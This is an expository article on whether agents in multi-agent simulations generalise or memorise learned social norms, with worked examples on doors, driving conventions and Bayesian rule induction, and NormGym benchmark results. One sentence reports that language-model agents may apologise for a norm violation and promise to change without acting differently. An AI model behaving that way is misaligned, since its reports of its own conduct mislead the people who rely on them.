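# Whether learned social norms generalise or are memorised in multi-agent simulations

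## What would it mean for an agent to generalise a norm rather than memorise it?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several programs, called agents, act in one environment and affect one another. Researchers use these simulations to study how a group comes to share rules of conduct and how new members learn them. An agent that behaves as the group expects by the end of a simulation may have learned the rule, or it may have stored what happened in the particular situations it met. Observers can tell which only when something changes, such as when the agent is moved to a different building or placed among different agents.

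### Norms, conventions and sanctions

A norm is a shared understanding of which behaviour is permitted, which a group upholds through sanctions, meaning penalties or disapproval for violations. A convention is the way of coordinating that everyone expects when several would work equally well, such as a shared name for a thing. Nobody needs to disapprove of someone who uses a different name, because the confusion it causes is enough to discourage it.

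Papers differ on what counts as a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) would count even a shared name, provided that the agents can reward or punish one another over it and that other groups, starting from similar conditions, settle on other names. A regularity that the environment explains is not a norm, as when all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same water source. The paper's test is to remove the agents' ability to reward and punish one another and see whether the pattern disappears. A pattern that survives may still be a norm if the same group enforced it earlier.

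Sanctions differ in how much an offender can learn from them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks a violator with a red X for one time step and deducts points, so the offending move is easy to identify. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), agents debate exam questions, and the established members answer a violator with "No response." and withhold their reasoning. That silence could be a response to anything in the violator's message. *SCENE* (2026), a test that takes place in simulated group chats, draws on how friends behave when someone makes a misplaced remark. They may ignore it, turn it into a joke or gossip about it later.

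People also learn from sanctions aimed at others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears it, but the friend learns something about what the role allows. An agent in a simulation can likewise learn from penalties that fall on others.

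In most of the experiments, one agent, the newcomer, joins a group without being told its norm. Researchers usually script the established members, called background agents, or train them beforehand to follow the norm. The agents then engage in repeated play, meeting similar situations many times under one norm, so that a sanction in one round can change what the newcomer does in the next. In NormGym, the newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. At least one background agent ignores the norm, so that there are violations to see.

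The newcomer is usually one of two kinds of program. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its total reward. It typically starts with no knowledge of the world and needs many attempts; Li and colleagues gave theirs a million steps for each norm. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its actions from a description of the situation in text or images. The model normally stays fixed during play, and the agent learns through the text that the simulation feeds back to it, such as recent moves, past sanctions and its own notes. Unlike the RL agent, it starts with everything the model learned in training. Leibo and colleagues welcome this because adults do not enter society as blank slates either, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent learned a norm in the simulation or recalled it from training.

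### A classification and what follows from it

The account of norms behind much of this work comes from a model of legal order. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) starts from the premise that in any order based on norms, behaviour follows a classification of acts as wrongful or not wrongful. Under law, an identifiable body deliberately chooses that classification. The simulations have no such body, so the newcomer has to work out the classification from what others do and punish.

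A group needs a shared classification so that its members can punish the same conduct together. In the model, a seller deals with two buyers at a price P and can save a cost c by cutting corners on a delivery. The only punishment is a boycott. Each buyer who stays away for one period costs the seller a profit of P − c, which the seller discounts by a factor δ because it lies in the future. One boycott deters the seller only if δ(P − c) is greater than c, and two deter if 2δ(P − c) is greater than c. With a price of 100, a saving of 55 and a discount factor of 0.9, a lone boycott costs the seller 40.5, less than the 55 saved, while a joint boycott costs 81. The buyers must therefore act together, but each judges deliveries by private standards that the other cannot predict. With a common classification, both buyers know what to punish and the seller knows what to avoid. *Normative Modules*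 (2024) describes punishment by third parties as turning a problem of cooperation into one of coordination.

A norm's classification is a function C: S × A → {0, 1}, where S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. C(s, a) is 1 if the group permits action a in situation s, and 0 if it does not. A situation has to include more than the place, because whether an agent may step up to a counter can depend on who is already queueing, or on what the agent did a moment ago.

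The sanction follows from the classification. In NormGym it is simply 1 − C(s, a), and the newcomer's reward at each step is

r = r_task − λ(1 − C(s, a)),

where r_task is what the agent earns from its errand and λ is the size of the penalty. Each of the two goals in an errand pays 10 points and λ is 20, so a single violation cancels the goal rewards of the whole errand. The forbidden move still works, however. An agent that breaks the norm gets where it was going, which means that it cannot discover the norm by finding out what is physically possible.

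Leibo and colleagues object to treating sanctions as numbers of this kind. In their theory, a sanction is information that changes what an agent expects people to do, and the agent has to learn even its meaning as approval or disapproval. This fits a language-model agent reading a rebuke better than it fits an RL agent losing points. Both views still require a group that reacts in a patterned way to some acts and not to others, and C records that pattern.

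### Four doors

Suppose a building has a left and a right red door, and a left and a right blue door. The people inside penalise anyone who uses a red door, but there is no sign. A newcomer walks through the left red door, is penalised, and avoids that door afterwards. It could have learned any of at least three rules that fit this behaviour, and each rule assigns a different set of values of C to the four doors.

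| Rule the agent may have learned | Left red | Right red | Left blue | Right blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid that door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid red doors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid left-hand doors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules agree about the one door the agent has tried. If the agent now walks through the left blue door and nothing happens, the rule against left-hand doors is eliminated. More trips through the two left doors would not distinguish between the remaining two rules, and neither would the right blue door, since both permit it. The agent would have to try the right red door, which only one of them permits.

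The agent's experience still leaves four possible rules. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort four doors into permitted and forbidden. The penalty at the left red door rules out eight of these, and the free passage through the left blue door rules out four more. An agent may still have good grounds for preferring one of the remaining four before any test, depending on how plausible each rule was initially and how well it fits the evidence.

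An agent has generalised a norm if it has learned what the norm depends on, which in this building is colour, and so behaves correctly in situations it has never encountered. An agent that has memorised the norm behaves correctly by recalling stored situations and responses, and it fails when the situation changes.

The line between memorising and generalising may not be sharp, since an agent that stores only the left red door could still hold back at the right one because the two look alike. The theory of Leibo and colleagues works much like this. The memory of a sanction also makes actions of similar meaning less likely, and two descriptions count as similar when swapping one for the other barely changes what the model predicts. Such an agent generalises exactly as far as its sense of similarity reaches. Memory therefore need not be a list of exact matches, but it remains to be asked whether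 the agent's sense of similarity follows the feature on which the norm depends. A blue door of the same shape, right next to the left red one, would help to test this. An agent that goes by general resemblance will tend to avoid the blue door, while one that goes by colour will use it.

### Three things called memorisation

In the simplest sense, an agent memorises a norm by storing the situations it has met in play, in effect keeping a list of places and what happened there. If it has only met the red door on the left, it does well there but badly at the red door on the right.

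Copying is different because the agent need not store any penalties. It sees everyone use the blue doors and does the same. It behaves correctly while there is someone to copy, but has no guidance when it is alone. It also copies habits that the norm does not require. Wynn and colleagues imagine a group whose norm requires a smiley face in every message, while one member also writes in lower case and another often uses exclamation marks. A newcomer that adopts all three habits satisfies the norm without knowing which habit the group enforces. Copying habits that a group shows but does not enforce is called over-imitation.

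A language-model agent can behave correctly by recalling text it read in training, before the simulation began. If a building forbids the use of red doors, a model that has read about red lights and red warning signs might avoid those doors before anyone has penalised it. If the building forbade blue doors instead, the same model would start out wrong. Researchers usually guard against this by using an arbitrary norm, or "silly rule", which has no practical purpose and which the model should not already know. In Wynn and colleagues' study, a group replaces the word "because" with "brimble". One of the 50 norms in NormGym allows agents to move only on even-numbered turns. Arbitrary norms make recall less likely but don't rule it out, because some resemble real ones. NormGym also has norms about which door to leave by and which way round a room to walk, and real buildings have those too.

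### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means that what an agent learned in one setting still works in another, which can differ from the first in several ways. The mildest change is a new episode in the same place. The newcomer starts from a different spot with a different errand, perhaps one that takes it past the right red door for the first time. Li and colleagues run this test in the café where the agents learned, giving everyone new starting positions and goals. An agent that had memorised enough about the café could still pass it.

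An agent's memorised map is useless in a new building, because the doors are in different places and the agent can rely only on their colour. NormGym has nine further layouts to test this, including a bank, a library and a cinema, all with the same norm.

Generalising to new partners is a separate matter, because the norm stays the same while the agents who follow it change. The new partners may take other routes, break the rule more often, or frown at violations that the first group fined. An agent that only adapted to the habits of its earlier partners will have trouble here. This kind of transfer also has a limit, because a norm applies only within the group that enforces it. If the occupants of the next building do not mind red doors, an agent that still avoids red doors there has generalised too far.

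If the next group allows red doors but penalises anyone who uses a double door, the rule an agent learned from the last group no longer helps. The agent can still carry over its skill at noticing sanctions and tracing them to the behaviour that caused them, which is known as normative competence. To test for it, Li and colleagues trained a model on 33 of their norms and tested it on the 17 they had held out. An agent that knows only the red-door rule could do well in every new building with red doors and still fail this test completely, because it has not learned how to work out new rules.

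### What a pass or a failure can mean

An agent that has memorised past cases and one that has generalised the rule behind them will give the same answers on those cases, so new cases are needed to tell them apart. Even on a new case, an agent can follow a norm by accident. If its errand ends beside a blue door, it will leave by that door whether or not it has learned a norm about doors. Li and colleagues therefore arrange their tests so that the shortest route breaks the norm. When the norm forbids the bottom door, for instance, the errand takes the agent to a seat whose nearest exit is the bottom door. Under these conditions, a scripted planner with no knowledge of the norms completed every errand but violated a norm each time. An agent can also avoid violations by standing still, so NormGym counts an episode as a joint success only if the agent finishes its errand and commits no violation.

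Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that walks through the right red door may not know the rule, or may know it but lose track of where it is or plan its route badly. Asking the agent does not settle which, since, as Anagnou and Salge warn, language-model agents may apologise for a violation and promise to change without acting any differently. A better check is to tell the agent the norm outright and run the same test. When Li and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the familiar layout, its joint success was 90.7%, compared with 44.0% when it had to learn the norms through interaction. Ignorance of the norm cannot explain the remaining 9.3% of failures, which came from the norms about timing, queues and shared resources, where an agent has to keep count or watch others. When told the norms about where an agent may go, which include the plain bans on particular doors,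 the model succeeded every time.

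## How do agents learn a norm from repeated play?

An agent that hasn't been told a norm has to learn it from experience, and what it stores from that experience limits where it can later behave correctly. Depending on its design, it may store a value for each action, a neural network shaped by penalties, a probability for each of several possible rules, or a routine that refers to roles instead of particular objects. Most of these designs predate language-model agents, but they are still useful for comparison because the researchers built the agent's memory and know what it contains.

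### A value for each action

The simplest learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, asked whether a whole population of learners could settle on one way of behaving without anyone in charge. Each agent repeatedly plays the same short game with changing partners. In one such game, two drivers meet at an intersection, and each can go or yield. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir (2009), in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence*, explain that both drivers do well only if they choose differently, so a population can settle on either of two rules about who yields.

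Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, used an even simpler game, in which two drivers each pick a side of the road. Both earn 4 points if they pick the same side, and both lose 1 if they do not. After each round, a driver revises its estimate Q(a) for the action a that it has just taken:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r,

where r is the payoff and α, the learning rate, sets how much a single round counts. Mukherjee and colleagues set α to 0.1. Suppose a driver starts with an estimate of 0 for both sides, picks the left and meets another driver on the left. Its estimate for the left becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If the next driver it meets is on the right, the two collide and the estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.26. The left is still ahead of the right, so the driver keeps to it, apart from the one round in ten in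 which it chooses at random.

These estimates follow what most other drivers do. If a share p of them picks the left, driving on the left has an average payoff of 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, and driving on the right has one of 4 − 5p. The left is better when p exceeds one half, so a small majority that arises by chance attracts more drivers and grows. Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 learners on a grid and considered a norm established once the average payoff reached 3.5. Learners that used the update rule above needed about 100 rounds, while those that counted how often their partners had chosen each side and played the best reply needed about 50,000. The left and the right became the norm about equally often.

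These drivers learn a convention, but the papers call it a norm. So does later work such as *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022), which studies norms that agents can break without being explicitly punished.

A driver stores only one estimate for each side of the road. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* (2007), Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau point out that their agents cannot tell partners apart and so must treat them all alike. What the agents learn therefore transfers to new partners without further learning, provided that the new partners drive on the same side. If they drive on the other side, the old estimates slow relearning. Where 95% of the others drive on the right, a driver's estimates settle around 3.75 for the right and −0.75 for the left. If it then moves to a place where everyone drives on the left, it needs 28 collisions before its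 estimate for the left is higher, or fewer if it randomly tries the left and is rewarded in the meantime.

Agents in the same population can also learn different conventions. Villatoro and colleagues made the payoffs depend on both agents' past choices and placed the agents in networks with a few highly connected members. When both agents learned from each encounter, clusters with opposite conventions formed around those members and persisted, so what an agent learned in its own cluster was wrong for the neighbouring one.

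The stored values also don't describe the situation. In the building with four doors, such an agent would keep one value per door. A penalty at the red door on the left lowers that door's value and leaves the other three unchanged, which is the simplest form of memorisation. To apply the penalty to the red door on the right as well, the agent needs a description of the doors that includes something the two red ones share.

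### Networks that learn from penalties

An agent can use a neural network to choose its next move from an image of its surroundings. The network tends to respond similarly to images that look similar. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents with such networks in a foraging game. In each episode of 1,000 steps, eight agents from a population of twelve walk around a grid and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

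The agents can also punish one another with a beam. The agent that uses it loses 20 points and the target loses 35. Köster and colleagues ran the game in three versions. In the first, nothing is forbidden and the beam only causes losses. The second bans the poisonous berry, and an agent that eats it changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot. An agent that hits a marked offender receives 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The third version also bans one harmless berry, with the same mark and the same penalty. The bans are built into the game, so the agents only have to learn to enforce and obey them.

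The populations never learned to avoid the poison without a ban. When there was a ban, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berry. This order makes sense because breaking a ban carries no penalty until other agents enforce it.

The extra ban doubled the number of forbidden berry types, so early in training the agents ate more forbidden berries. Later they ate fewer than agents with only one ban, and they avoided the poison better throughout. Köster and colleagues also compared total rewards, including points lost to punishment, over ten stages of training. After correction for ten comparisons, populations with the extra ban did significantly better only in the middle of training, in the third stage (p = 0.0005) and the fourth (p = 0.003). A steadier benefit was that these populations kept punishing accurately,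 whereas some with a single ban relapsed into hitting innocent agents. The group loses 55 points for each mistaken hit and 20 for each justified one.

Köster and colleagues favour the explanation that banning the harmless berry gives agents more practice at aiming at marked agents, a skill they also need for the poisonous berry. Further runs are consistent with this explanation but don't settle it. The benefit of the extra ban tended to be larger with more players, more types of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but none of these trends was steady. For instance, in a range from six to ten players, the benefit peaked at eight.

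Enforcement transfers easily from one ban to the other because the game puts the same mark on every offender. An enforcer can fire at marked agents without learning which berries are banned. The punished agent has a harder task, because it must trace the penalty to something it ate. It learns to avoid certain colours, which works across the map because a berry has the same colour wherever it grows. But each population played under one set of bans throughout, and the poisonous berry kept its colour, so an agent could do well by learning each forbidden colour separately. This leaves open whether practice with two bans would have helped an agent learn another one later.

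### Predicting what the group will punish

In the foraging game, everyone can see from the mark who has broken a rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed this cue. Nothing in their games is forbidden at the start, and an act counts as a violation only if the group has tended to punish acts like it. Each agent therefore has a second network, a classifier that predicts from another agent's behaviour whether the group would disapprove.

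The classifier learns from every occasion on which one agent was close enough to punish another. For each occasion, all the agents receive the image that the potential punisher saw and a record of whether it fired its beam, with not firing counted as approval. If the classifier gave disapproval a probability Ψ, its loss is −log Ψ when the agent fired and −log(1 − Ψ) when it did not. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the agent fired and 2.30 if it did not. Training lowers the average loss, which brings the predictions closer to what the group does. The trained classifier is an estimate of the function C, which sorts behaviour into permitted and not permitted.

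To give agents a reason to express the disapproval they can predict, Vinitsky and colleagues give an agent a bonus for punishing someone when the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more. If the agent punishes when the probability is lower, it receives a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. If it doesn't punish, it gets neither. Agents comply because they seek reward and lose some when others punish them.

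This creates a norm where there was none. At first the agents fire roughly at random, and by chance some behaviours attract more fire than others. The classifiers learn this difference and the bonus makes the agents act on it, which gives the classifiers a clearer pattern to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

The test used a game about planting berries of three colours, where each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field. Everyone gains if the group concentrates on one colour, but half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and can turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who is doing which work. Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers concentrated more on a single colour and earned more than groups without them. Some of these groups settled on blue, though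 no agent prefers it. Results were similar in a game where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

Agents can also use the beam selfishly, for example to drive a competitor away from a berry. The classifier treats these shots as disapproval too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest patterns it learned were as simple as agents firing at anyone who might compete for a visible berry. So a network can predict sanctions accurately by learning something other than a norm.

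Two variations in the cleaning game show that the classifier depends on its supply of examples. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had observed itself, the group did better than one without classifiers but worse than one with access to all sanctions. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the group's total reward rose sharply early on and then fell. One possible reason is that once the norm succeeds and nobody commits the violation, the network gets no examples of it and may forget how the group used to respond.

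Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps. A frozen classifier can still work with new partners who punish the same things, since it predicts the reaction of the group rather than of particular members. It can also judge new situations to the extent that they resemble old ones in the features the network uses. For example, it might predict a penalty at the right red door because of the door's colour or because of its shape. If it relies on shape, it would also predict a penalty at the blue doors. If the group changes its norm, the frozen classifier will keep predicting the old one.

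### Inferring the rule from what people do

Someone who watches people use a building can often guess the rule about its doors without ever seeing a penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn in this way. The agent starts with a list of candidate norms and gives each one a prior, which is its probability before any observations. For each candidate, it then works out a likelihood, meaning how probable the observed actions would be if everyone knew that norm and tried to follow it. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of the norm after the observations, once the agent has rescaled the results so that they add up to 1:

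P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm).

Suppose a newcomer to the building with four doors assigns a prior of 0.6 to there being no norm, 0.2 to a ban on the left red door only, and 0.2 to a ban on all red doors. The newcomer also assumes that people are equally likely to choose any door they may use. The probability that someone takes a particular blue door is then 1/4 if there is no norm, 1/3 if only the left red door is banned, and 1/2 if both red doors are banned.

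The newcomer now watches five people come in, all through blue doors. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.6 × (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.00059, 0.2 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.00082 and 0.2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.00625 for the three possibilities. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.08, 0.11 and 0.82.

| Entries seen, all through blue doors | No norm | Left red door banned | All red doors banned |
|---|---|---|---|
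| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The newcomer has come to favour the general rule, which bans every red door, over the narrow one, which bans only the left red door, although nobody has broken a rule or penalised anyone. Under the narrow rule, some people should have used the right red door, and the chance that five in a row would avoid it is only (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13. A penalty at the left red door could not have shown which rule was in force, because both rules ban that door. Compliance can therefore be evidence for a general rule, and the newcomer can apply that rule at a red door it has never tried.

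The calculation assumes that people would choose evenly between the doors without a norm. If the red doors lead to an empty car park, people will avoid them anyway, and a newcomer that does not know where the doors lead will wrongly become confident that they are banned.

The newcomer must also allow for violations. If it assumes that rules are never broken, seeing one person walk through the right red door reduces the probability of the general rule to zero. Suppose it instead assumes that people break whatever norm exists one time in ten. After five entries through blue doors and one through the right red door, the ban on all red doors has a probability of 0.39, and the other two possibilities have 0.31 each. The violation greatly reduces the general rule's lead, but more observations can restore it.

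Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build this tolerance into the likelihood. Their agent plans what each other agent would do under a given norm and treats higher-value actions as exponentially more probable. An action worth 2 points less is about seven times less likely, but still possible.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's test environment, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a river fills with dirt. Each agent has a territory and a visible role. The researchers combined simple terms and thresholds into 68 candidate norms. One forbids moving to a spot that has apples and lies in someone else's territory. Another requires a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted to clean it within 20 steps. Three experienced agents followed five of the norms, while a fourth, the learner, started with a low prior for every norm and had 300 steps to work out which five they were.

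The learner became confident of most of the five norms within that time, whereas RL agents that learn norms from sanctions need millions of steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because this learner starts with an accurate model of its world, can see every action and has the right norms on its list of candidates. But its confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer has to run after the cleaner to pay, and it often failed to do so, which the learner treated as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

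The more serious problem was that the learner accepted too many norms. By the end of the episode, it had found 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four true norms and nine false ones. In some cases, it had mistaken facts about the environment for norms. For example, it inferred that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because the river was cleaned regularly and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

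Other false norms were near-duplicates of true ones. Comparing every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too long, so the agent updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one, and this produced the near-duplicates. In the building with four doors, such an agent would compare the ban on the left red door only with the absence of a norm. Ten entries through blue doors would then raise the ban's probability from a prior of 0.2 to 0.82. In the table, where the ban on all red doors also explains the same evidence, that probability falls to 0.02. An agent that updates norms separately therefore learns the general rule and keeps the narrow one as well.

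Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method needs no sanctions, so they could also test whether norms can be passed on by observation alone. They let agents die and replaced them with novices. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a novice could learn it from all five other agents. Duties attached to a role did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, because a novice often had only one agent in the same role to learn from. When three agents started with no norms, they still converged on some, many of them arbitrary.

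The learner stores a probability for each rule. Because the rules refer to kinds of things, such as apples and foreign territory, they apply unchanged to an orchard the agent has never visited. This generality follows from how the rules are written and is not an experimental result, since the experiments tested the learner in the same kind of environment where it had watched the others.

### A rule that is missing from the list

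The learner can only choose among the candidates it has. Suppose people in the building actually avoid left-hand doors and use only the right-hand red and blue doors, but the newcomer still considers only its three original possibilities. If the newcomer treats rules as unbreakable, it eliminates the ban on all red doors when the first person uses the right-hand red door. Two candidates remain. Every entry makes the ban on the left-hand red door more likely relative to the absence of a norm, because under that ban each permitted door is slightly more probable. After 20 entries, the newcomer gives the ban a probability of 0.99.

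The newcomer is now almost certain of a rule that nobody follows. It will correctly avoid the left red door but wrongly use the left blue one. More observations will only make it more certain, because the true rule is not among its candidates and so cannot gain probability. The error doesn't show in the posteriors, which add up to 1 whether or not the list contains the true rule. An agent could notice the error by checking how well its best candidate predicts behaviour, since a ban on the left red door alone cannot explain why nobody uses the left blue one.

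Even with a complete list of possible rules, the newcomer can generalise only if it starts out preferring some of them, such as rules that mention a single colour. If it gave equal priors to all 16 ways to sort the four doors, it would learn nothing about the other three from a penalty at the left red door, because for each of those three, half of the remaining possibilities would permit it and half would forbid it. Considering the possibilities one by one also soon becomes impractical, since there are more than a million ways to sort 20 doors.

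Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's 68 candidate norms are a compromise between these problems. They are few enough to check, and all use terms that make a difference in the environment. The researchers therefore did part of the generalising before the simulation began, by choosing those terms.

### Roles instead of particular objects

Rules about apples and rivers don't apply in a setting that has neither. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) wanted an RL agent to carry its behaviour into a different kind of setting, so they wrote norms in terms of general roles, actions and objects. In their store, a buyer must get the goods, must pay at the place for paying, and must get the goods before paying. A separate mapping, the grounding, connects these terms to a particular setting. It maps the buyer to a simulated robot called Robby, getting to Robby's picking behaviour,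 the goods to a pack of batteries, and paying to a wireless transfer.

The robot Robby receives its main reward only when it has fulfilled all the norms, so it learns how to comply with them and does not have to discover them. Tomic and colleagues compared two ways of describing a store with 13 items to the robot. The full description used 162 numbers to give details of every item, and the robot failed to learn the task in nearly all of ten attempts. The shorter description used 39 numbers to give details only of whatever currently counted as the goods or the place for paying, and to indicate that other objects were present. With this description, the robot learned the task in nearly all attempts.

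The shorter description also made it possible to reuse the learned behaviour. When Tomic and colleagues changed the grounding so that a drill counted as the goods, Robby fetched the drill and took it to the register without further training. They then transferred the behaviour to a factory yard, where a slower robot called Forky has to lift a box off a conveyor belt and leave it at the hatch of a container. The box replaced the goods, lifting replaced getting, and leaving the box replaced paying. Forky completed the task in most episodes, while robots trained from scratch made no significant progress in four million steps. Another 200,000 steps of training in the yard did not improve the transferred behaviour.

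Here the agent stores a routine of finding the goods, getting them, taking them to the right place and paying. The routine carries over to new objects and new surroundings, which is further than any of the other designs reached in a test. But the researchers supplied the grounding, without which a robot in the factory yard could not know that the box corresponds to the batteries. In the building with four doors, the method would let an agent follow a routine for leaving by a permitted door, and do the same in any other building, but only if someone told it which doors are permitted, which is what a newcomer has to find out.

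Sanctions can also depend on roles. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), agents choose roles by keeping a value for each, which they update in much the same way as the drivers. Some necessary roles have low payoffs, so self-interested learners leave them unfilled. A norm in this model is a table of how much the holders of each role reward or punish the holders of every other role. A search procedure makes random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff minus a penalty for each rule in the table. The resulting norms typically redistribute rewards towards necessary roles whose own payoffs are too low.

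Because these sanctions depend on an agent's role, not its identity, a new member receives the same treatment as its predecessor. But members apply the table of sanctions automatically and cannot refuse. Yaman and colleagues note that, with the right table, a group could steer its members towards any behaviour. The model can therefore explain how sanctions teach roles, but it does not address how a newcomer would learn the table.

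### From trained agents to language models

More recent work mostly uses agents that run on language models, although Li and colleagues still trained RL agents in NormGym. A language-model agent can try to work out a norm from only a few sanctions. In some designs, as in *Normative Modules*, it can also consult an institution's published rulings, which leaves it less to infer.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan anticipated part of this change when they suggested that a language model could supply the priors over norms, or judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in ordinary language. This would ease the problem of the missing rule, because a language model can state many rules that no researcher has thought to list. It might also identify that a box on a conveyor belt can serve the same role as goods in a store.

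In exchange, the researchers lose control of the priors, which now come from the model's training text. Suppose the model associates red with prohibition and assigns a prior of 0.6 to the ban on all red doors and 0.2 to each of the other two possibilities. A single entry through a blue door then raises the probability of the ban to 0.72. The newcomer with the original priors needed several entries to become that confident.

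## Do language-model agents carry a learned norm into new situations?

A language model can state a general rule after seeing very little, and a rule in words can apply in any building, depending on what the model has concluded. An agent that concludes "leave by the left door" can use that rule in a library it has never entered, whereas "stay out of the third cell in the second row" only describes the place where it learned. Li and colleagues built NormGym to test such conclusions by having a newcomer learn a norm in a café and then follow it both there and in a different building.

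### Fifty norms and a frozen belief

NormGym's 50 norms fall into four families, which differ in what an agent has to keep track of. The 12 access norms depend only on which cell the agent enters. For example, a norm may ban the use of one of three exit doors or the chairs in one part of the room. The 11 procedure norms govern how or when the agent acts. One allows only clockwise movement around the outer ring of the room, and another requires a pause after every two moves. Each of the 16 coordination norms prescribes a shape for the queue at a counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase, so the agent has to watch where others are standing. The 11 allocation norms divide up something scarce, for example by limiting how many agents can be in a zone or by giving each of three social groups, which wear different colours, its own door.

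The learning phase lasts 200 steps, with six to ten agents in the café. At each step, the model receives an image of the room and a list of everyone's positions, then moves in one of four directions or waits. It also writes down its current best guess at the norm, with a confidence between 0 and 1. When the newcomer completes its errand, a successor enters with the same memory. The instructions state that a social norm may apply and that breaking it carries a 20-point penalty.

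Li and colleagues then freeze the last belief and give it to the model in six test episodes. Three take place in the café, the seen layout, with new starting positions and goals, and the other three in one of nine unseen layouts. In each set of three, the newcomer belongs to each social group once. The main measure is joint success, the share of episodes in which the newcomer finishes the errand without a violation. Some norms need special staging so that the direct route breaks them. For example, if only one agent may occupy a zone, background agents are already there when the newcomer arrives, and they leave only once the newcomer reaches the edge.

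The model can still observe what happens during the test, and all the background agents now follow the norm. A newcomer with a wrong belief about the queue might join it correctly by standing at its visible end. Simple copying is unlikely to explain most of the successes, because GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of eight norms after the background agents took up an irrelevant habit.

### From the café to other buildings

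Each cell gives joint success in percent, first in the café, then in the unseen layouts. The RL agent is the better of the two that Li and colleagues trained.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 / 69.4 | 48.5 / 54.5 | 66.7 / 54.2 | 30.3 / 24.2 | 55.3 / 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 / 44.4 | 45.5 / 57.6 | 20.8 / 29.2 | 48.5 / 36.4 | 44.0 / 40.7 |
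| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 / 36.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 37.5 / 14.6 | 15.2 / 15.2 | 24.0 / 16.7 |
| RL agent | 44.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.0 | 12.7 / 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 / 100.0 | 84.8 / 84.8 | 91.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 90.7 / 88.7 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best in both settings. It reached about 96% of its goals both in the café and elsewhere, so its failures came mainly from breaking norms. Four smaller open models had joint success rates between 0% and 4%, but they also missed at least half of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they follow norms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, but no NormGym results for them had appeared by early December 2026.

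Opus 5's four-point drop could be due to chance. Each setting has 150 episodes, three for each of 50 norms, and Opus 5 succeeded in 83 in the café and 77 elsewhere. If the episodes were independent, a 95% interval for the change would run from a 15-point loss to a 7-point gain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 36 successes to 25, it would run from a 16-point loss to a 2-point gain. These intervals are rough because all the episodes for one norm depend on the same frozen belief. All three models did slightly worse in the unseen layouts, so a small real loss is plausible, but the results are also compatible with no loss.

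The unseen layouts were only a little harder. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 136 episodes in the café and 133 in the other buildings. When it had to learn the norm, its success rate was 46.7 percentage points lower in the café and 48.0 points lower in the other buildings. Most of the shortfall in the new buildings was therefore already present in the café, so learning the right norm is a larger problem for the model than carrying it into a new building.

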